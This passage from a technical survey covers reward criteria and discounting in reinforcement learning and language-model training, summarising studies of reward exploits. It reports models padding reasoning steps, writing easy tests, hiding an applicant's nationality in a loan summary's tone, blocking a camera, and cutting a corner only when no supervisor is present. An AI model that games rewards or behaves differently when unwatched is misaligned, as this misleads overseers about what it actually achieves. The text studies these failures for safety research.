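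Knox and Stone designed most of their experiments this way to find out whether positive circuits keep agents that weight future reward heavily from reaching a goal that ends the task. A program used each trainer's key presses to build a model that predicted how that person would reward each action in each state, and the agent used these predictions as its reward.

The first experiment used mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 people who had trained agents in an earlier study. They trained new agents on each model with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top during the last 500 episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99,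 18 of the models produced that same result.

For every model, the agent trained with a discount factor of 1 collected more predicted reward per episode than the agent trained with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

This experiment mainly tests the criterion, because the reward models stayed fixed. Its weakness is that the trainers had taught agents with a discount factor of 0 and might have rewarded an agent with a higher one differently. Knox and Stone also point out that a better learning algorithm might have found policies with more reward at discount factors between 0 and 1.

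They therefore repeated the test with live trainers, whom they recruited online and randomly assigned to agents with different discount factors. The task was a grid of 30 squares in which the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The agent moved every 0.8 seconds and replanned over the whole grid about 40 times between moves, so it acted almost optimally for the rewards it expected. A session ended when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

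Success fell as the discount factor rose. The group sizes and test results imply that all 10 agents reached the goal five times at a discount factor of 0, as did 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups were small, but a difference as large as that between 0 and 1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0006).

Of the 42 reward models that the trainers produced, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Trainers did adapt to agents that discounted future reward less. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at 0.9 complained that the robot responded only to punishment. But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit somewhere in the grid.

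In the worked example, the loop beat the goal at both low and high discount factors. Here, the agents that ignored the future entirely did best. The results differ because a trainer can look ahead and reward each correct move as it happens, so the agent doesn't have to reach the goal to be rewarded.

### The same grid without an end

Knox and Stone then made the task continuing, so that an agent also counted the rewards it earned after reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times, the highest success rate in the experiment. The differences between discount factors below 1 were not significant. With a discount factor of 1, where the totals are infinite, 12 of 23 agents succeeded.

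This result also concerns the criterion and agrees with the theory. A generous trainer in effect adds a constant to the reward at every step, which can't change the optimal policy if no policy can end the task.

A discount factor of 0.99 also helped agents reach the goal when their starting square or the route changed, an advantage that the success rates didn't show. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned to reach the goal and started them from each of ten squares off the best route. Of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. When Knox and Stone blocked the best route near its end, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at a discount factor of 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1, and none at values below 0.9.

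The patient agents seem to have learned where the goal was, while the impatient ones learned a series of moves. Knox and Stone caution that agents with different discount factors may have had different amounts of experience on the ten squares, which could explain part of the first result.

### Limited planning brings the trouble back

Few real tasks are small enough for an agent to replan everything between moves. Knox and Stone therefore tested an agent that planned by simulating 40-step paths from its current square. This agent updated its estimates for nearby squares far more often than for distant ones. Many common learning algorithms have a similar bias towards places the agent can reach quickly.

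In the continuing grid, with a discount factor of 0.99, this agent took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the agent that replanned everywhere. Both agents had the same criterion and discount factor, so the delay was a failure of learning. All value estimates started at 0 and the trainers' rewards were mostly positive, so the squares an agent had visited soon looked better than unvisited ones. Knox and Stone suspect that this kept agents near the start, where the trainer had no chance to reward the moves that led to the goal.

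For agents with this local bias, making the task continuing no longer significantly improved performance in the grid. It helped in mountain car at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but performance still fell as the discount factor rose above 0.7.

A last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Agents that planned fully in the continuing version again did best. But in the version that ended at the pit or the goal, agents with limited planning reached the goal ten times more often than agents that planned fully (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planners were less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, a designer could test a reward with a weak algorithm, see the agent reach the goal, and discover the exploit only after improving the algorithm.

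Knox and Stone warned that a different interface, set of instructions, algorithm or task might change their results. For applications at the time, they recommended agents that consider only immediate reward, because nobody had solved local bias. For research, they thought a better direction was agents that give heavy weight to future reward in continuing tasks.

### Reward functions tuned to one discount factor

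The rewards in these experiments came from people with no special training. Experts usually write reward functions by trial and error, and they may settle on one that works only with the discount factor they happened to use. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the designer wants the agent to be fed for as many of them as possible.

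A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such functions with Q-learning at discount factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99. They trained ten agents for each pairing of reward function and discount factor, and counted the steps on which the agents were not hungry across 2,000 episodes.

Then they ranked the reward functions at each discount factor and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.07 between the rankings at 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between those at 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between those at 0.8 and 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A designer who knew how well a reward function worked at one discount factor could therefore predict almost nothing about how well it would work at another.

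Booth and colleagues retrained some of the functions 1,000 times to rule out luck. The table gives the average number of fed steps, out of a possible 400,000, for three of them. The researchers did not report a rerun of the first function at 0.5.

| Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.8$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | | 94,300 | 12,600 |
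| −0.05 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 9,900 | 81,600 | 99,100 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100,700 | 107,300 | 98,100 |

The first two functions seem to fail for different reasons. The first gives positive reward only when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, so a patient agent should eat as often as it can. Its poor result at 0.99 is probably due to slow learning, especially since the count includes every episode from the start of training.

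The second function makes being hungry slightly worse than being hungry and thirsty. An agent that drinks therefore loses reward until it reaches the food. With a discount factor of 0.5 and food at least four steps from the water, this loss outweighs the discounted value of eating, so the criterion itself makes the wrong behaviour, staying thirsty, optimal.

The third function did well at all three discount factors. It is the designer's true measure scaled down, with 0.05 subtracted at every step. Every episode has the same length, so neither change affects which policy is best. Booth and colleagues had picked it as the best function at 0.99, but in the reruns at 0.8 it also beat the function they had picked as best at 0.8. Overfitting to a discount factor is common in their data, but a designer can avoid it.

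Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. To check each reward function, they calculated a nearly optimal policy at the participant's discount factor. This part of the study therefore tests what the reward and criterion favour, independently of how well an algorithm learns.

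When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the reward functions led to the right policy, but only 47 percent did when the corners were opposite. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for neither. This ranks the four conditions sensibly enough, but the optimal policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Doing so earned the agent 0.3 points per step, while the long walk to the food risked thirst and its penalty.

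Of the participants, 83 percent chose reward values by judging how good each condition was in itself. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions, and they note that Knox and Stone's untrained participants had thought about reward in the same way. They studied only one task, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

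### Average reward against discounting

Comparisons between average reward and discounting are harder to interpret because researchers usually have to change the algorithm along with the criterion. In Mahadevan's 1996 comparison of R-learning with Q-learning, for example, R-learning's advantage could have come from the criterion, the careful tuning or the way each algorithm explored.

The restarting version of the worked example shows this sensitivity to exploration. Suppose R-learning has settled on the loop, so its estimate of the gain is 1 and a pass through the loop counts as 0. If the agent learns separately from each step of an attempt, the first step counts as −1, because it earns nothing. The prize on step 20 initially raises only the estimate for the step before it, and the increase moves back by about one step per attempt. After a single successful attempt, starting another still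 looks worse than looping, although repeated attempts earn five times as much. Without a reason to keep exploring, the agent returns to the loop and stays in a suboptimal cycle like those Mahadevan observed. Q-learning has the same difficulty, so such a cycle is not evidence against average reward as a criterion.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, mostly uses discounting. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that few deep algorithms for average reward exist, and that researchers who train with discounting usually report the total or average reward instead of the discounted sum. The paper adapts soft actor-critic, a widely used discounted method that also rewards the agent for varying its actions, to the average-reward criterion.

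*EVAL* (2025), which develops another average-reward method, reports that earlier studies found such algorithms outperformed discounted ones on MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot tasks. These results are encouraging for the practical use of average reward, but they provide little evidence about exploits. Many of the tasks reward forward movement on every step, so a fast, stable gait scores well under either criterion, and a difference in scores is more likely to reflect how well the algorithms learn.

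*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) trains well-known discounted algorithms and scores them by average reward. This relies on the discount factor being close enough to 1 that both criteria favour the same policy. If an agent scores badly, the algorithm may have failed to learn, or it may have learned the right policy for a horizon that was too short. The study was designed to examine the difficulties of continuing tasks, so it tests algorithms and does not settle which criterion to use.

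None of these experiments compares a repeatable exploit with a slower goal under both criteria while keeping everything else the same. The small calculated examples are still better evidence on that question than the deep learning results.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shortened the horizon to prevent exploits that take several steps to set up. The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, which is the same as using a discount factor of 0. To keep the agent from acting aimlessly, an overseer adds reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later, without seeing how they turn out. Knox and Stone's trainers did much the same when they rewarded each correct move of an agent that ignored the future.

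Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in tasks with two steps. In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward first for the correctness of its tests, but not their coverage of the problem, and then for how many of them its program passed. Ordinary training counts the second reward towards the first step, so the model could gain by making its tests easy. Under MONA, the reward for the program did not affect how the model learned to write tests.

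Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each, with the same rewards. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA but worse programs, which did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, which they think affected what it explored.

The second test involved loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. It earned 1 point if it matched the recorded answer and lost 1 if it didn't. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality predicted every answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted 70 percent of them. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

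$$0.7\times1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The model scored higher with ordinary training than with MONA because it learned to convey the applicant's nationality indirectly through the tone of the summary. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model's decisions changed, but the MONA model's did not.

These tests have only two steps, so they can compare only two horizons. The third used a grid of 16 squares, where Farquhar and colleagues could calculate policies for every horizon from 1 to 50 steps. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The designer wanted one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected one going in. The agent could score twice by interfering with the camera first. Over a full episode, this exploit beats the goal whenever there is time for it, because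 a second point offsets 100 steps of penalties and an episode has only 50.

Without approval from an overseer, agents with very short horizons didn't solve the task, those with somewhat longer horizons pushed in a single box, and those with long horizons commonly used the exploit of blocking the camera. With accurate approval, even an agent with a horizon of one step behaved as intended. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but some horizons still gave good performance without the exploit. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the exploit appeared only at longer horizons.

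This is a direct test of the horizon, because the program calculated the policies and every agent in a given comparison received the same approval. It resembles the discount window in the worked example, but the upper edge has a different cause. Patient agents in that example preferred the loop because its rewards never stopped, whereas here the exploit takes longer than the goal, so only an agent with a long horizon considers the exploit's reward.

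A shorter horizon therefore helps against exploits that need preparation, but it can make quick ones more attractive. In the worked example, an agent with a horizon of one step would loop forever unless the overseer added more than 1 point of approval for setting out. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to its tests.

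Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works by steering agents away from the exploit before they discover it, which would make the change of horizon less important. They trained a neural network in the camera grid, starting from a policy that always used the exploit. With MONA, the network unlearned the exploit and switched to the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. Avoiding discovery can't explain this switch, so the incentive must have changed.

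The approval must also not depend on results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome of a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision. The exploit returned because the agent received approval for summaries that led the copy to use nationality. The agent still maximised only its immediate reward, but that reward now depended on the later outcome.

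The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good long-term strategy unless the overseer recognises its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which expert players first thought was a mistake. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' exploits. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

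## Reward sums, length and discounting in language model training

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In decision-process terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the task ends when the model stops writing. On problems with checkable answers, developers commonly give 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The expected total is then the chance of a correct answer, and extra text affects it only by changing that chance. Length affects the total directly if developers add points for each reasoning step or discount the final point by the number of tokens before it.

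### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

A single point at the end of a long answer doesn't show which part was wrong. Some developers therefore use a process reward model, a second model that scores each reasoning step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) built one in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They sampled eight continuations from each step of an answer and labelled the step correct if any continuation reached the right result. A step that adds nothing can pass this test, because a continuation can still reach the right result after it.

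Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained on maths problems. It earned 5 points for a correct final answer, plus a score between 0 and 1 for each step. Six steps scoring 0.9 each therefore earned 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

The model learned to write many short steps. One answer began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to single words such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. These scores were low but positive, so every extra word raised the total, which reached 146 points. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9 percent before training and 30.6 percent after training on final answers alone. Training on the summed step scores lowered it to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training problems, and it fell further later.

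A meaningless step with a positive score is a positive circuit, because the model can repeat it for more reward. Finishing the answer ends the reward, so the model has an incentive to keep repeating the step instead, like the agent in the ending version of the worked example. The total reward is finite only because answer length is limited.

Gao and colleagues propose two rules that bound the sum. If $p_k$ is the score of step $k$, the first rule, Clip, replaces it with

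$$r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\;0)$$

A step that scores above the threshold $\eta$ earns nothing, and a step that scores below it loses points. Subtracting $\eta$ from each step's score is the usual constant penalty, and capping the result at zero means that repeating even a good step never adds reward.

The second rule, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. In an answer with $K$ steps,

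$$r_k=\begin{cases}p_k-p_{k+1}&\text{if }k<K-1\\p_{K-1}&\text{if }k=K-1\\0&\text{if }k=K\end{cases}$$

The scores in the middle cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and the sum is just $p_1$, the score of the first step.

We can compare the rules using an invented answer with three useful steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The model can pad it with either ten filler steps that score 0.2 each or ten repeats of a sound step that score 0.95 each.

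| Rule | Three useful steps | With ten fillers | With ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 4.6 | 12.1 |
| Average per step | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Clip, $\eta=0.5$ | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Averaging deters the fillers but still favours the repeats, because they score higher than the rest of the answer. When Gao and colleagues artificially padded correct solutions, they similarly found that averaging could favour a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough. A length penalty could favour every kind of padding they tried, including nonsense. A fixed penalty per step prevents padding from being favoured only if the penalty is larger than the extra step's score.

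Delta makes the total reward almost independent of the step scores, but the scores still guide learning because the training update credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. These rewards add up to $p_k$ plus the reward for the final answer, so a step gains nothing by setting up later high-scoring steps, much as under MONA. Training was stable, although the update slightly favours writing another step over stopping because the last step gets no score of its own. The total for the whole answer is the same either way.

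Accuracy was 30.3 percent with Clip, 30.7 with Delta and 31.4 with both. The step scores therefore added less than a percentage point to the accuracy reached by rewarding final answers alone. Clip and Delta did much more to prevent harm than to improve on that simpler reward. Larger models also gained little, and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct did slightly worse when it always chose the most likely token.

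### Scoring an answer by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing itself. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished answers, they typically rank each answer by its lowest-scoring step, since one wrong step can ruin a solution. The paper's method, PURE, trains on the same measure:

$$\text{maximise }\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min(p_1,\dots,p_n)\bigr]$$

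Clip and Delta change the rewards but still sum them, whereas PURE changes the optimality criterion from the sum to the minimum step reward. Under PURE, the three answers in the table would score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating a good step does not improve the score, because an extra step cannot raise the minimum.

In practice, PURE gets close to the minimum by reweighting the scores, so that the rest of the training program can go on adding them up:

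$$p_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-p_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-p_j/T}}\;p_i$$

When $T$ is small (the experiments used $T=0.1$), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the reweighted scores sum to roughly that score. The worst step and every step before it therefore receive roughly the lowest score as their return, and the steps after it receive roughly zero.

With ordinary summation of rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to summation making the model more likely to produce reasoning steps that discuss how to approach a problem, which scored well, and less likely to produce steps that carry out the solution, which could be wrong. The model therefore learned to think about problems without solving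 them.

With the minimum, the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3 percent. Training on checked final answers alone gave 48.3 percent and needed about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. The best result, 53.3 percent, came from combining PURE with checked answers for a tenth of the problems. Most of that lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5 percent with the combination and 60 percent with either method alone. The three methods' averages over the other four benchmarks were within a point of one another. The combination also had the highest average for the other two models in the study, two to three points above the next best method.

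Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed exploits but didn't eliminate them. When the process reward model was the only source of reward, the step scores began to rise around step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The language model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. A process reward model scores text in the order it appears, so it gives such an opening a high score before it can detect that no solution follows. The minimum probably makes this worse, because an answer with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Checking a tenth of the final answers greatly reduced this exploit.

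Cheng and colleagues found another exploit when they compared each step with the average step in other answers to the same question. They subtracted the average once per step, so an answer with more steps lost more, and the model began putting its whole answer into one enormous step.

Checking answers didn't prevent every failure either. In a run with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these answers no reward didn't help much, because the model produced forms of repetition that the detector missed.

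### Discounting the final reward

Long reasoning costs computing time, so some developers want the model to reach a correct answer in fewer tokens. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2025 by Alex Ayoub and four colleagues, does this with a discount factor. If an answer contains $K$ reasoning tokens, its reward is

$$\gamma^{K}\times(\text{1 if correct, otherwise 0})+\text{reward for correct formatting}$$

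This need not reduce accuracy. As we saw, when only success earns reward, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest chance of success and takes the fewest steps of any policy with that chance. The theorem also holds within any finite set of policies, which matters because no real model can represent every policy.

The discount factor has to be very close to 1 because answers contain hundreds of tokens. Suppose a model can reason for 500 tokens and be right 90 percent of the time, or for 200 tokens and be right 80 percent of the time. The longer reasoning scores higher only when $\gamma^{300}>8/9$, which requires a discount factor above about 0.9996, equivalent to an effective horizon of about 2,500 tokens. At 0.99, a common setting for games, the shorter and less accurate reasoning would score much higher.

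On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's answers by 22 percent and Llama 3 8B's by 13 percent, with almost no change in accuracy. Results varied more for two larger models on harder problems. Each cell gives the figure without discounting, then with it.

| Benchmark | Phi-4, accuracy (%) | Phi-4, tokens | Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5 14B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
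| AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 |
| MINERVA | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 |
| OLYMPIAD | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 |

Answer length fell in every case, but both models' accuracy on OLYMPIAD fell too. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns optimal policies, which training may not find, and because a discount factor close enough to 1 for one problem may be too low for another. The large gains also deserve some caution, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two of them.

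Among the discount factors that matched or beat the accuracy of undiscounted training on the training problems, Ayoub and colleagues reported the one that gave the shortest answers. Their results therefore show that a designer can find a discount factor that saves tokens with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that every value near 1 has this effect. When they varied the discount factor for another model, lower values kept shortening its answers but could also make them less accurate.

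The discount applied only to reasoning tokens. When it covered the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out the formatting tags that the checker needed, or shortened the answer itself by dropping zeros from long numbers.

### Dividing the training loss by answer length

Answer length can also affect training when the reward doesn't depend on it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, samples several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

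GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to the training loss by the number of tokens in the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. If half the answers in a group are correct, their advantages are 1 and −1, and the push on each token is as follows:

| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
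|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Among correct answers, the update favours short ones. Among wrong answers it favours long ones, because each of their tokens loses less probability.

Dividing the loss by response length biases the update without changing the objective to reward per token. The stated objective is still expected total reward, under which every wrong answer scores zero, whatever its length. A reward rate would divide expected reward by expected time, which would make long failures worse than short ones. If the model earned $g$ points per token on average, a wrong answer of $L$ tokens would have a surplus of $-gL$. The divided loss instead favors long wrong answers over short ones, and it agrees with the reward rate only in favoring short correct answers.

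Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer during training and maintained the model's reasoning performance. They found the same division by length in several widely used programs for PPO, an older training method, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from earlier stages of training, where every text fills a context of the same length and the division does no harm.

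*RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently derives the same bias. In its experiments, a simpler training method that used both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one that used only correct answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the bias makes answers shorter when the model is mostly right and longer when it is mostly wrong. It describes the effect as fairly small in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in a related method called GSPO.

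Results from a much larger model seem to suggest the opposite. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model and at first left out the division because they wanted longer reasoning. Answers became far too long and repetitive. After retraining the original model on shortened answers, they restored the division to control length.

The two findings are compatible. Without the division, the update follows the stated objective more closely, but that objective doesn't penalise length, so answers can keep growing if longer ones are more often correct. Tang and colleagues also changed other parts of the training between the two stages, so their account doesn't isolate the effect of the division. A designer who wants shorter answers can penalise length in the reward, as discounting does, and then knows what the model is supposed to maximise.

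### Reward per task and reward per minute

Even when each task gives a single reward at the end, the choice of criterion can determine whether honest work or a shortcut scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent earns 1 point if its program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 60 percent of the time and takes 30 minutes. A shortcut that targets the tests without solving the problem passes 50 percent of the time and takes 5 minutes.

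| Criterion | Honest work | Shortcut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per task | 0.60 | 0.50 | Honest work |
| Points per minute, starting the next task at once | 0.02 | 0.10 | Shortcut |
| One task, discounted at 0.99 per minute | 0.44 | 0.48 | Shortcut |
| One task, discounted at 0.999 per minute | 0.58 | 0.50 | Honest work |

Ordinary training on final answers scores each task separately and ignores how long it took, so it favours honest work here. An agent that maximises its reward rate over a long queue of tasks should take the shortcut, which earns 6 points an hour, compared with 1.2 for honest work. For a single task, the shortcut is better only if the discount factor is below about 0.993 per minute, which corresponds to an effective horizon of a little over two hours.

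A time penalty has the same effect as discounting. If the developer subtracts more than 0.004 points per minute to save computing costs, the shortcut scores higher even when every task counts separately. A long wait between tasks has the opposite effect. If the agent must wait more than two hours after each task before starting another, honest work has the higher reward rate, because the 25 minutes saved by the shortcut are then a small share of the total time per task.

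Allowing retries can also make the shortcut earn more reward per task than honest work. If the agent can keep submitting programs for half an hour, and each attempt at the shortcut has an independent chance of passing, at least one of six attempts will pass about 98 percent of the time, even though none of the programs solves the problem. Honest work still succeeds only 60 percent of the time.

### Loops that earn reward and loops that don't

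The boat race in the AI Safety Gridworlds gives the same reward for laps and for stepping back and forth, so the two tie under every criterion. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 language models of four sizes on this reward with GRPO. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 of the 25 points available in 50 steps, but their hidden score, which measures progress round the track, was near 0. Steady laps would have given a hidden score of about 50.

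The models never tried a lap, but exploring more would not by itself have given them a reason to switch to laps. Telling a model what the task is can help. The hidden score of Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which had no training on the task, rose from −9 to 22 when the prompt asked it to complete laps.

In another gridworld, the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour. A short path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The designer wants the agent to take the long way round every time, so the hidden score subtracts 30 points for every crossing, supervised or not. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. The gap of 15 is what we would expect if it crossed the tile in every unsupervised episode. Crossing in those episodes gives a higher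 total and discounted reward, since the agent gets the same reward for reaching the goal in fewer steps.

A third gridworld shows a clearer failure of learning. The agent has to reach a goal worth 50 points on an island, loses 1 point per step, and ends the episode if it walks into the water. The smaller models learned to head for the water. Drowning after a few steps loses fewer points than wandering for 50 steps, so training reinforced it, although reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. One run of the largest model found the goal, but its other runs didn't. Çağatan and Zhao tried comparing individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and a bonus for varied output. None of these reliably fixed the problems.

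Language model agents also get stuck in loops that earn nothing. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it away. The agent has 50 steps and earns reward only for success. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained agent that repeated the same impossible action until its steps ran out, and another run in which the agent went back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. These loops aren't exploits, because they earn no reward. Total and discounted reward both favour finishing the task, so the loops must come from what the agent failed to learn.

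Dupty and colleagues subtract a fortieth of the success reward whenever an action produces an observation the agent has already seen in that episode. With this penalty, 11.5 percent of the agent's steps repeated an earlier action or observation, compared with 45.3 percent for an agent trained with GiGPO, a different method. Because the training methods differed, the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

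Dupty and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled test. They trained two agents with identical settings, except that only one had the penalty, and compared them after 100 training steps. In familiar rooms, the agent with the penalty repeated observations in 37 percent of steps, compared with 59 percent for the other agent, and found the object it was looking for in 88 percent of episodes, compared with 77 percent. The results in unfamiliar rooms were similar, and the agent with the penalty completed considerably more tasks in both.

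This penalty isn't potential-based shaping, so it can change which successful route scores best. An agent that has to revisit the same places many times loses part of its reward, and 40 repeated observations cancel the reward for success. The penalty's effect on repetition also varies with the task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, repeated steps fell only from 43 to 41 percent in the comparison with GiGPO.

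*DeLoop* (2026) addresses the same problem without using rewards. It defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation, and uses only such repeats to train the agent to do something else. The agent still looped when it had a summary designed to preserve its past actions, so forgetting can't fully explain the loops.
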